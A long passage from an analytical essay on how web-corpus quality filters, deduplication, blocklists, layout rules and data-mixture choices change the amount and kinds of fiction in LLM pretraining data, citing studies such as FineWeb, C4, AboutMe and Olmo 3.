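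These shares give a rough idea of the amounts in full-size corpora. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, gives a figure of 3.6 trillion for the corpus that Li and colleagues built with DCLM-fasttext. If Wettig and colleagues' percentages held for both, FineWeb-Edu would contain about 17 billion tokens of Creative Writing and Li and colleagues' corpus about 190 billion, or roughly 13 and 150 times the size of BookCorpus. The true figures could be quite different, because both developers used stricter cut-offs than Wettig and colleagues did, and different crawls.

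### What the label mixes together

The Creative Writing label includes poems and lyrics as well as stories, and a filter could treat them very differently. If stories made up 60% of the label before filtering and verse 40%, an overall factor of 0.7 could mean that both had a factor of 0.7, or that stories had 0.3 and verse 1.3. In the second case, the published factor would greatly understate how harsh the educational filter is on stories.

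Stories probably supply most of the tokens because they are longer than poems. A 4,000-word chapter has as many words as twenty 200-word poems. This is a guess about the web, and Wettig and colleagues did not divide the label further.

Some fiction also falls outside the Creative Writing format. Role-play on a forum would probably count as Comment Section, which covers any discussion page with several posts, and Audio Transcript includes film transcripts. Both formats lost share under FineWeb-Edu and gained it under DCLM-fasttext, as Creative Writing did. Adding the missing fiction would therefore be unlikely to reverse the direction of either result, unless the fiction in those formats fared very differently from the other pages in them.

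The factors of 0.7 and 2.9 are also averages over pulp, genre and literary fiction, because all three get the same label.

### Topics as clues to the kind of fiction

WebOrganizer's topic labels offer some indirect evidence. The Literature label covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and other humanities subjects, and Wettig and colleagues told Llama to label fiction by its subject matter instead. In their example, a book excerpt about a first date belongs under Social Life. By the same rule, erotica should mostly go under Adult and a detective story under Crime & Law. Many song lyrics may end up in Entertainment, which includes music.

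| Topic | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% (1.2) | 7.7% (1.6) |
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.3% (1.2) |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 2.2% (0.7) | 3.3% (1.1) |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% (0.2) | 4.7% (1.5) |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% (4.0) | 3.2% (1.4) |

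The FineWeb-Edu filter raised Literature's share of the corpus and lowered Creative Writing's, so a model trained on the filtered text would see proportionally more writing about literature and less creative writing. This fits the earlier inference that a study guide should score higher than the novel it explains. The corpus had about 2.6 Literature tokens for each Creative Writing token before filtering and 4.5 after FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-fasttext lowered the ratio to 1.4.

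The Adult figure is the most informative because it sets a firm limit. After FineWeb-Edu's classifier was applied, the Adult share rounded to 0.0%, which means it was below 0.05%, so at most 15 million of about 2.2 billion tokens of Adult text remained. If a tenth of the original Adult text, or 220 million tokens, was erotic stories, no more than 7% of those stories could have survived, even if every remaining page were an erotic story. DCLM-fasttext kept about 18% of Adult text, slightly more than random selection would have.

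This limit applies only to stories that the classifier labelled Adult. A romance novel with one explicit chapter might be split across thirty web pages, most of them labelled Social Life.

Fiction is probably too small a part of the other topics to draw a similar conclusion about them. Social Life also covers family, friendship and community, and Entertainment covers celebrities, television and nightlife. DCLM-fasttext slightly reduced the share of Social Life but nearly tripled that of Creative Writing, so the share of love stories may well have grown while that of other pages about relationships shrank.

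A story's topic might still help predict whether it survives filtering. FineWeb-Edu's classifier quadrupled the share of History and cut that of Social Life by almost three-quarters. If topic affects the scores of stories the way it affects those of other pages, the remaining fiction should contain proportionally more historical tales and fewer contemporary romances than fiction on the web does. Wettig and colleagues released the full corpus with each document's topic, format and quality scores, so anyone can check this by counting the Creative Writing pages within Social Life or History before and after either filter.

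How a study treats sexual content can also change what it counts as literature. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for Nvidia on 25,000 web pages that human annotators had labelled by quality and type. One type, "Books and Literature", included short stories published online. But annotators had to rate any page with pornographic, lewd or profane language as low quality and, by default, file it under "Miscellaneous". A count based on such labels could show that fiction survived filtering well because much of the erotica had never been labelled as fiction.

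### What happens as a filter gets stricter

Wettig and colleagues measured each filter at only one cut-off. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) had earlier varied the strictness of a single filter and tracked how much text resembled novels. The filter imitated GPT-3's, including its partly random decision about whether to keep each page. Its classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from those in OpenWebText2, a public collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

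Gao's version discarded 41% of pages with the strictness parameter α set to 1, 64% at 2, 76% at 3 and 93% at 8. OpenAI's original filter discarded about 98.7%.

To measure fiction, Gao trained a second classifier to distinguish BookCorpus2, a collection of self-published novels, from pages linked on Reddit. If the filter favoured good text in general, stricter settings should raise the proportion of novel-like pages by removing junk, which looks nothing like a novel. The proportion should fall if the filter only favoured pages like those Reddit users share.

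The proportion of text resembling novels stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then fell sharply. Text resembling abstracts of medical papers followed the same pattern but began to fall earlier. Gao took this as support for the second prediction. Mild filtering mostly removes text that resembles neither novels nor Reddit links. After that, a stricter filter has to remove novels or web articles, and this one removed novels disproportionately.

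Gao also trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters at each of six filter settings, always on 40 gigabytes of filtered text. The 13 tests included LAMBADA, in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage from a novel, and the passages are chosen so that the final sentence alone is not enough to guess the word. On most tests with a clear trend, scores rose with mild filtering and fell with heavy filtering. The proportion of novel-like text began to drop first, and LAMBADA scores began to drop after the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of the original pages.

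This order fits the idea that losing fiction harms a model's grasp of fiction, but does not prove it. Every model had the same amount of training text, so a shortage of text cannot explain the drop, but stricter filtering also changed many other things about the corpus. Gao attributes the delay to LAMBADA and BookCorpus2 not being quite the same kind of text. Cleaner text may also have made up for the missing novels for a while.

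The measure of fiction is also imprecise, because the second classifier could only classify a page as more like a self-published novel or more like a page linked from Reddit. It might well have counted a chatty diary entry as a novel. Unlike GPT-3's filter, this one had no books among its reference texts, so OpenAI's version may have kept more fiction at the same strictness.

Wettig and colleagues used DCLM-fasttext to discard 85% of their corpus by tokens, and Creative Writing's share nearly tripled. Under Gao's filter, novel-like text had begun to decline before that point. Strict filtering therefore does not necessarily reduce fiction's share. It seems to strengthen whatever preference the filter already has, so DCLM-fasttext may favour fiction by even more than a factor of 2.9 at the 90% cut that Li and colleagues used.

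### Prize-winning books and self-published novels

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing whether literary merit affects a filter's scores. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter, using 80 million words each from Books3, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit as the reference set and 240 million words from Common Crawl as the contrast. They then scored whole books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. These American awards have separate categories for fiction, poetry, drama and several kinds of nonfiction.

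The filter's scores for Pulitzer winners depended heavily on the category. Nonfiction and longer fiction scored well, while poetry and drama scored badly. In this comparison, even the books in BookCorpus had a better chance of passing the filter than the winning poems and plays. Gururangan and colleagues called BookCorpus fan fiction here, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it more accurately as self-published novels.

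The results are harder to interpret because Books3 supplied both reference texts for the filter and some of the prize-winning books. The direct overlap is probably small. Parmar and colleagues list Books3 at 25 billion tokens, so a sample of 80 million words is about 0.4% of it, and few of the scored books can have been in the sample. But the classifier could have learned features that Books3 files share, such as the conventions of commercial publishing or traces of the conversion from ebook to plain text.

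Any such advantage would have helped the prize-winning novels from Books3 but not BookCorpus, so it is risky to conclude much from a gap between the two. The low ranking of poetry and drama is more reliable, because plays and poems from Books3 would presumably have benefited too and still scored badly.

Another part of the same study suggests a reason for this. Gururangan and colleagues scored 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers and found that, other things being equal, pieces with first- or second-person pronouns scored about 5 percentage points lower, and each doubling of length added about 9 points. Plays are mostly dialogue, which often uses "I" and "you", and poems are usually short. If these effects carry over to fiction, a long third-person chapter should score higher than a short first-person story, regardless of quality.

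In a third test, Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score about 12,000 essays from an English-language exam. The examiner's mark was a weak predictor of the filter's score, and the essay question was a far better one. The highest-scoring essays were about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. These results make it doubtful that GPT-3's filter could separate good fiction from bad, although it may well have separated novels from poems.

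The test covered books, so it doesn't directly show how the filter treats fiction on the web. The filter normally scores web pages, including the text that surrounds a story.

### Pages from writers' websites

Lists of which websites survive filtering can be mistaken for evidence about fiction. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and grouped them into 50 topics by the words on those pages. They then scored one other page, chosen at random from each site, with ten quality and language filters.

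The most typical words in one group of sites were "writing" and "books". When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top 10% of all pages, an imitation of GPT-3's filter kept 24% of this group's pages, and a filter that used only Reddit-linked pages as its reference kept 20%. The group's pages therefore made up about 2.4 and 2.0 times as large a share of the data after filtering as before. A filter that used only Wikipedia as its reference kept 18% or less, since the group was not among the five that survived it best.

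Gao's filter also used Reddit-linked pages, yet it reduced novel-like text at strict settings. The two results are probably compatible because most pages on a writer's website are not fiction. They are more often book reviews, essays, event announcements and advice for other writers, and some of these closely resemble the articles that Reddit users share. Results for the social roles that people gave on their "about" pages support this explanation. The GPT-3 imitation kept 34% of essayists' pages, which placed essayists among the five best-surviving roles, alongside historians, news correspondents and game developers.

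Hobby writers may have done worse. The imitation of GPT-3's filter gave low scores unusually often to a group of general personal blogs, which lost 16% of its pages when Lucy and colleagues removed only the bottom 10% overall. This group might include fan writers who post stories on a personal blog, but the study has no label for them. The study's figures show that pages by people who write about books can stay in a corpus while the share of fiction falls.

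### Newer corpora with format labels

More recent work has made better counts possible. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026) used a Google model to label a million Romanian web pages with FineWeb-Edu's educational score and WebOrganizer's topics and formats. They trained a small classifier to predict all the labels together, and kept pages with an educational score of at least 3.5. Their before-and-after charts cover topics and the education level a reader needs, but not formats, so they don't show how filtering changed the amount of Creative Writing.

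The educational filter removed most pages at preschool and primary school level, even though its rating scale reserves the highest score for text suited to young pupils. The filter may therefore remove more children's stories than its prompt suggests. This evidence is weak, because most simple pages on the web are not children's stories.

Negoiță and colleagues found that their Romanian filter raised the share of pages about food, while the English educational filter lowered it, even though both filters used the same rating scale. Creative Writing's factor of 0.7 in English may therefore not hold for fiction in Romanian or any other language.

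The largest of these resources is Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0*, which has 23.6 billion documents. It gives each document a format label from WebOrganizer and a subject code from a free counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System. Dewey has separate numbers for English poetry (821), drama (822) and fiction (823). If the free version follows the same plan, and the labelling model applied it to stories themselves as well as to writing about them, a simple query could separate stories from poems. The query would not separate pulp from literary fiction, since Dewey puts Agatha Christie and Virginia Woolf under the same number.

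## Deduplication, word lists and layout rules

Rule-based cleaning and deduplication removed 88% of Wettig and colleagues' starting text before they counted Creative Writing. These steps remove copies, pages with forbidden words and pages with an unusual layout, without rating quality, and any of them can remove fiction as a side effect. Researchers have measured how such steps affect web text in general, but have rarely counted the stories, poems and plays in it. The effects on particular kinds of fiction described below are therefore deductions from the published rules, except where a named study measured them.

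### How MinHash finds copies

With billions of pages, comparing every pair would take far too long. MinHash, a technique from 1997, reduces each document to a short list of numbers that a program can compare quickly. Penedo and colleagues used it for FineWeb in three steps:

1. The program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of different runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that occur in either.
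2. It applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number from each function. For any one function, two documents have the same smallest number with probability *s*.
3. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group.

All 8 numbers in a group agree with probability s^8, so all 14 groups fail to agree with probability (1 − s^8)^14. The probability that the program matches the two documents is

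1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The table applies this formula to some cases from fiction.

| Similarity s | Probability of a match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About one in two billion | Two stories with the same plot, told in different words |
| 0.5 | 5% | A novel and a copy of its first half |
| 0.6 | 21% | A revised edition with one word in 20 changed |
| 0.75 | 77% | A chapter and a version with a quarter of it cut |
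| 0.8 | 92% | A chapter and a version with a fifth of it cut |
| 0.82 | 96% | A revised edition with one word in 50 changed |
| 1 | 100% | A story reposted unchanged |

The program keeps one randomly chosen document from each group of duplicates, so a story reposted unchanged loses its extra copies. Revised editions are less predictable, because changing one word alters all five runs that contain it. If an author changes one word in 50, evenly spaced, a tenth of the runs in each version are missing from the other, and the similarity is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. When a writer turns fan fiction into a commercial novel by changing the names, both versions could easily survive, because if one word in 25 is a changed name, the similarity is 0.67 and the probability of a match is only 43%.

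The program also groups two documents if each matches a third, even when they don't match each other. A series of light revisions can therefore link a first draft to a very different final one, and only one of the drafts stays in the corpus.

This kind of deduplication removes copies of a text but keeps stories that share only a plot, so a thousand romances about enemies who become lovers can all stay in the dataset. Hugging Face distinguishes it from "semantic" deduplication, which compares meaning and can match paraphrases, and which FineWeb did not use.

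Bandy and Vincent counted duplicate fiction in BookCorpus and found that 2,930 of its 7,185 different books occurred more than once, six of them five times. Removing the extra copies would cut the number of files by 35% without losing a title. MinHash would probably miss some of them. For example, the copy of *Hopeless* in the romance folder has only 30% of the text of the copies in other folders, so MinHash would have about a 0.1% chance of matching them. The duplicates come from BookCorpus's genre folders, so the 35% can't be used to estimate how often stories recur on the web.

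### One crawl at a time or all together

Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly, so developers must choose whether to remove copies within each crawl or across all of them. Penedo and colleagues expected more deduplication to be better, so they first deduplicated FineWeb's 96 crawls together, starting with the newest and comparing each older crawl with all the newer ones. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored barely higher than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores, matching those of a model trained on RefinedWeb, a strong earlier corpus.

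To find out why, they examined a crawl from 2013. Deduplication across all crawls had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text within that crawl alone, which left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on this text did better than one trained on the kept text, which contained more ads, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A plausible explanation is that good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so the pages left in an old crawl are disproportionately junk. Penedo and colleagues tested the models on knowledge and common sense, and did not look at stories separately.

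FineWeb's method gives extra weight to fiction that stays online. A story that 30 crawls fetched from the same address can appear 30 times in the corpus, while deduplication across all crawls would leave one copy. A story posted shortly before the last crawl has had little chance to accumulate copies.

Posting the same fan story on several sites puts it in even more crawls. Suppose each of the 96 crawls has a 20% chance of fetching any given copy. A story on one site then appears in about 19 crawls. If the author posts it on three sites, each crawl has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3) of fetching at least one copy, so the story appears in about 47. Deduplication within each crawl removes only the extra copies in that crawl.

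Widely copied classics gain in the same way, and deduplication misses some of their copies even within a single crawl. One site may put a whole novel on one page while another puts each chapter on a separate page. A chapter that makes up a twenty-fifth of the novel has a similarity of only 0.04 with the full text, so both remain in the dataset.

Short poems can escape deduplication because of the text around them. If two sites print the same 100-word poem, each with 50 words of its own, the pages have a similarity of 0.49 and about a 5% chance of being matched. For a 4,000-word chapter with the same amount of extra text, a match is almost certain.

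Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, tested a method that would catch these cases. It finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in two documents, regardless of its position in either, and cuts it from one of them. If a review quotes a novel at length, the method could remove the quoted passage from the novel.

Copies of a text can also come from different sources. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that most developers deduplicate each source separately. A novel found in both the web crawl and a book collection would therefore stay in the training data twice.

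### Putting weight back on repeated documents

Some corpus builders now remove all the copies they can find and then deliberately repeat certain documents. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) did this in *FineWeb2*, a corpus in more than 1,000 languages other than English. They kept one copy of each document, recorded how many there had been, and used that number along with signs of quality to decide how often to repeat it. This "rehydration" improved average test scores. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, also gives documents with more copies a higher weight, but caps the weight of very large groups of copies, which usually contain spam or standard page text. The cap could also limit the weight of the most widely copied classics.

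According to *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), such schemes usually end up weighting a document roughly by the logarithm of its number of copies. If the weight were 1 + log10(copies), a novel with 1,000 copies would have a weight of 4 and a fan story with 10 copies a weight of 2, so the novel would appear twice as often. Without deduplication it would appear 100 times as often, and with complete deduplication the two would appear equally often.

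Developers can also choose which copy to keep. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus of 99 crawls plus curated collections, in which exact copies made up about 17% of the documents. When documents nearly match, its developers prefer curated copies to web pages and newer copies to older ones. They then decide which text to repeat in training. If the curated collections include a proofread edition of a classic, that edition replaces the web copies, and the developers choose how much weight to give it.

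### Repetition and memorisation

Models memorise repeated text more easily. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a corpus made from a 2019 web crawl, with and without deduplication, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the output tokens from the model trained without deduplication were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. With deduplication, the figure was below 0.2%. Given the first 32 tokens of a text that had duplicates in C4, the model trained without deduplication reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

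*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation, but found that models could still memorise text with many copies in the original corpus, probably because no method finds every copy. A model should therefore be able to recite a widely copied classic more easily than a story posted once. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not study fiction separately, and much of the duplicated text in C4 was computer-generated, such as flight ads that differed only in places and dates.

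The result does not extend to clichés. "A breath she didn't know she was holding" has eight words, far short of the 50 tokens needed to count as a copied passage. Thousands of different stories could still contain it after the strictest deduplication tested.

### Word lists and adult sites

C4's developers dropped every page containing at least one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones 427.

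Longer pages are more likely to be removed because every extra sentence is another chance to include a listed word. Bandy and Vincent's figures for BookCorpus give a rough estimate for self-published novels. They found words from the same list in 984,028 of its 74 million sentences, or 1.3%. If these sentences were spread evenly, a 4,000-word chapter of about 308 sentences would contain four of them on average and have less than a 2% chance of containing none. A 300-word story would have a 73% chance of containing none. In practice the words cluster in certain books, so more chapters would pass than this suggests. The list could still remove much ordinary popular fiction as well as erotica, since one mild swear word is enough to exclude a page.

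If a romance were published one chapter per page, the list would tend to remove the explicit chapters and keep the others, so a model would learn from the courtship and the wedding but not the sex scenes. If the whole novel were on one page, a single listed word would be enough to remove all of it.

The list also ignores context. It contains "dick" and "ass", so it could remove parts of *Oliver Twist*, which has a sick child called Dick, and of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, in which Puck gives Bottom an ass's head.

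Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered subjects such as medicine, law, religion and gaming. The researchers did not count fiction, so the share of stories among the removed pages is unknown.

They found that pages mentioning sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed, more so than pages mentioning racial or ethnic groups. In a small sample of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Fiction about sexual minorities probably faces a similar risk. For example, a filter can remove a chapter of a coming-out story because it quotes a bully's slur, even if the story has no sex scene.

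The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. This suggests that stories narrated in the first two dialects are at risk of removal. It is weaker evidence about novels that use them only in dialogue, because Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to assign a single dialect to each page.

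FineWeb's developers removed every page from sites on a public list of adult websites. Whether this filter removes a piece of erotica depends on where it was published. If a site devoted to erotic stories is on the list, the filter removes even its tame stories, while an explicit story on a general fan fiction archive can pass. Adult pages nearly disappeared under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which suggests that a later filter may still remove the explicit story.

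### Newer evidence on harm filters

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured how many mentions of real, named people each of seven filters would remove from five samples of a 2024 crawl. Each sample had about 103,000 English pages. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Three classifiers trained to recognise toxic language each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but they also removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

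Part of this gap comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. The percentages do not apply to invented characters. They are also low partly because the researchers removed single sentences, whereas C4 dropped the whole page. Dropping the whole page matters far more when the page holds a long chapter.

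The most useful finding for fiction is that the filters often flag different sentences. The Pile's toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier from Dolma, another open corpus. A violent or sexual scene could therefore remain in one corpus and be removed from another.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also imitated GPT-3's quality filter with two sets of reference texts. With Wikipedia as the reference, the filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. With pages linked from Reddit, it kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Harsh language does not seem to lower a page's score on this kind of filter, so a word list may be more likely than this filter to remove a violent thriller.

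It is hard to know how much of this applies to commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones usually gave little detail about harm filtering. The reports for GPT-4, an early Claude model and DeepSeek-V3 did not describe it at all.

### Layout rules on dialogue, verse and plays

Layout rules are meant to remove menus, lists and other text that is not continuous prose. C4's developers deleted every line that did not end in a full stop, question mark or other terminal punctuation. Penedo and colleagues found that this removed too much text for FineWeb, and replaced it with milder rules that apply to whole pages. The table shows how much text each rule removed in their tests on a 2019 crawl.

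| Rule | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| C4: delete lines without terminal punctuation | About 30% |
| FineWeb: drop pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| FineWeb: drop pages where at least 10% of characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
| FineWeb: drop pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

The three FineWeb rules together removed about 22% of tokens. Most prose fiction should pass them, because it consists of full sentences and rarely repeats a line. If all of it passed, its share of the corpus would rise by a factor of 1/0.78, or about 1.28. Layout rules that remove poems may therefore increase the share of novels.

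Dialogue is more vulnerable to another C4 rule, which deletes lines of fewer than three words. FineWeb's developers kept this rule but rejected the one on punctuation. In the imaginary romance page's kitchen quarrel, both corpora would therefore lose "Why?" and "Don't." but keep the longer replies, some of which would then seem to answer the wrong remark. If C4's program did not count a closing quotation mark as terminal punctuation, it would also delete most lines that end in speech. FineWeb's 30-character rule would drop the whole quarrel only if two-thirds of the remaining lines were shorter than that, and even a line as short as '"You never asked me," she said.' has 31 characters.

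Verse does worse if text extraction preserves its line breaks. In one common edition of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", only the first and last of the 14 lines end in a full stop or question mark. C4's rule would delete the other 12. The remaining two lines would fall short of C4's minimum of five sentences, so C4 would discard a page containing only this poem.

The sonnet would narrowly pass FineWeb's rule, since 2 lines in 14 is 14%. Adding three lines of at least three words each, such as a title, a credit and a copyright notice, would lower the figure to just under 12% if none ended in punctuation, and the page would fail. Free verse with very short lines could also fail the 30-character rule.

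Poems with refrains can also fail the 10% limit on repeated lines. A villanelle has 19 lines, and two of them each appear four times, so repeats make up about a third of the poem even without counting first appearances. Many song lyrics would fail because of their choruses. Hugging Face inspected the pages that its punctuation rule removed and described short lists and page elements such as "Home" and "Sign up", but did not report how much verse was among them.

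Play scripts often put the speaker's name on a line of its own. C4's rules would delete those lines, leaving the speeches without showing who is talking. FineWeb's three-word minimum would also delete most of them, because few characters have names that long. An earlier FineWeb step drops pages with many repeated lines, so it may remove some scripts entirely because the same names recur throughout a play. A comedy of quick exchanges is at more risk than a tragedy full of long speeches, because names make up more of its text. A script that puts the name and the speech on the same line would mostly avoid both problems.

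## Books and mixture choices outside the web filter

After filtering, developers choose how much text to take from each topic and whether to add whole books. Either choice can change fiction's share of the training data about as much as an educational filter does. Developers have published more about their topic mix than about their use of books, and few have given exact shares for either.

### Reweighting by topic

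To build Llama 3, Meta trained a classifier to sort web pages by the type of information they contain. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used less text from categories that are "over-represented on the web, for example, arts and entertainment". The report does not define "arts and entertainment" or give the size of the cut. The category probably includes celebrity news and film reviews, but it may or may not include short stories, so the cut could have removed a lot of fiction or almost none.

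Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to adjust the balance between subject areas for Qwen2.5. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), which collects what several developers have disclosed about their data, notes that Alibaba did not publish the resulting shares.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its training data, has published far more. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that the institute developed for its Olmo 3 models:

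1. They train a "swarm" of small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures of topics and sources.
2. They test every model on 52 tasks and fit an equation for each task that predicts a model's error from its mixture.
3. They calculate which mixture has the lowest predicted average error, with a limit on how often any text may repeat.

The equation for one task is

error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

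where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m kinds of text, and c and the a's are fitted numbers. If the a for literature is negative, more literature lowers the error on that task. Literature therefore earns a large share only if it helps with the chosen tasks. About half of the 52 are mathematics or programming, and most of the others are questions about general knowledge, science or common sense. LAMBADA, the test on passages from novels, is one of the few that use fiction, and no task asks the model to write a story.

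Chen and colleagues applied the method to Li and colleagues' filtered web corpus, combined with code, mathematics, academic PDFs and Wikipedia. The table compares the original shares with those in two of the resulting mixtures. They recalculated every share for one mixture whenever the corpus changed, and reused some earlier ratios for the other to save computing time. The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

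| Text | Original share | Recalculated in full | Partly reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Literature | 5.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Web: Entertainment | 7.1% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Web: Social Life | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Web: Adult | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Web: Science, Math & Technology | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| All web pages | 79.9% | 53.1% | 33.6% |
| Literature as a share of web pages | 7.3% | 9.1% | 8.0% |

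Literature's share of the whole corpus fell in both mixtures because code, mathematics and PDFs replaced some of the web pages. Most other web topics fell even more, so Literature's share of the web pages rose. Social Life, where WebOrganizer's rules would put many love stories, fell from 4.4% of the web pages to 3.5% in one mixture and 3.3% in the other.

The two mixtures improved average test performance by almost the same amount, about 12%, although one had 1.8 times as much Literature as the other. A developer who wanted more literature in a corpus might therefore lose very little test performance. The experiments used models with one billion parameters, and neither mixture is the final one for Olmo 3. The share of Literature is also only a rough guide to the share of fiction.

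The choice of test can matter more than the method. Wettig and colleagues optimised topic shares separately for two tests. The best predicted mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, cut the share of Social Life from 4.8% to 0.1%. The best one for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, raised it from 4.8% to 6.1%. If love stories are cut or added in proportion to the rest of Social Life, a developer who aims for exam scores would remove nearly all of them, and one who aims for common sense would add some.

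### The mixture behind Olmo 3

The final Olmo 3 corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, has 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a strong shift towards science and software among the web pages. Its developers also changed how they used quality scores, ranking each page only against others on the same topic. They dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of every topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A story about a first date is therefore ranked against relationship advice instead of science articles.

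The average number of copies of a page depends on its quality rank x, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

copies = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) if x is above 0.4, and 0 otherwise

The developers chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that each supplied its planned number of tokens. Dolma 3 Mix has about 55% as many web tokens as the pool it came from. If a topic had that ratio and the simplest allowed curve (p = 1, λ = 0), C would be about 3.1. A page at the 50th percentile would then have a 31% chance of appearing, while the highest-scoring pages would appear 1.85 times on average. An ordinary cut-off that kept the top 55% would include each of these pages once. This method therefore strengthens the classifier's effect on which pages are included within a topic.

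Those preferences may favour fiction. The classifier resembles DCLM-fasttext and uses the same two sources of positive examples, plus two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. These probably include some fiction, because people often ask chatbots for stories. If the stories in OpenHermes already help fiction score well, the added ones should help it further. The report gives no figure for Creative Writing because the developers sorted pages by topic, not format.

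The topic labels are imprecise. In a test on 20,000 pages, the fast classifier found only 57.5% of the pages with the reference label Adult. Much of the erotica in the pool could therefore have entered the corpus under another topic.

Dolma 3 Mix has no book collection. Web pages supply 76.1% of its tokens and academic PDFs 13.6%, and the rest is code, mathematics, research papers and encyclopaedias. By contrast, *Dolma* lists books among the sources of AI2's first large corpus, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes tests in which Project Gutenberg books made up 1.2% or 1.3% of a 50-billion-token mixture for a late stage of training. Those books came to only about 600 million tokens, less than half the size of BookCorpus.

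Olmo 3's developers preferred to save small sources for a later training stage, but their 100-billion-token mixture for that stage has no book collection either. It is mainly mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning, with general web pages making up 22.5%. Even if 5.4% of those pages were Creative Writing, as in Wettig and colleagues' DCLM-fasttext selection, Creative Writing would make up only 1.2% of the mixture. The developers also dropped very long web documents, which may have removed some novels posted on a single page. So most of the fiction Olmo 3 learned from was probably short stories and separate chapters.

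### Pirated and purchased books

Other developers have relied on books much more. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) repeats Meta's figures for the first LLaMA model, whose training data was 4.5% books and 82% text from two web sources. In the investigation that Roland and So cite, a third of the books were fiction. If that share also holds by length, novels made up about 1.5% of the training data. If 1.9% of the web text was Creative Writing, as in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, the web sources contributed about another 1.6%. Under these assumptions, books would have nearly doubled the amount of fiction.

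Many of these books were pirated. Anthropic also downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, which led to the class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*. On 20 July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement of $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Pawlak reported in *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026) that payments would begin at the end of the year at the earliest, and later if anyone appealed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) then reported several appeals.

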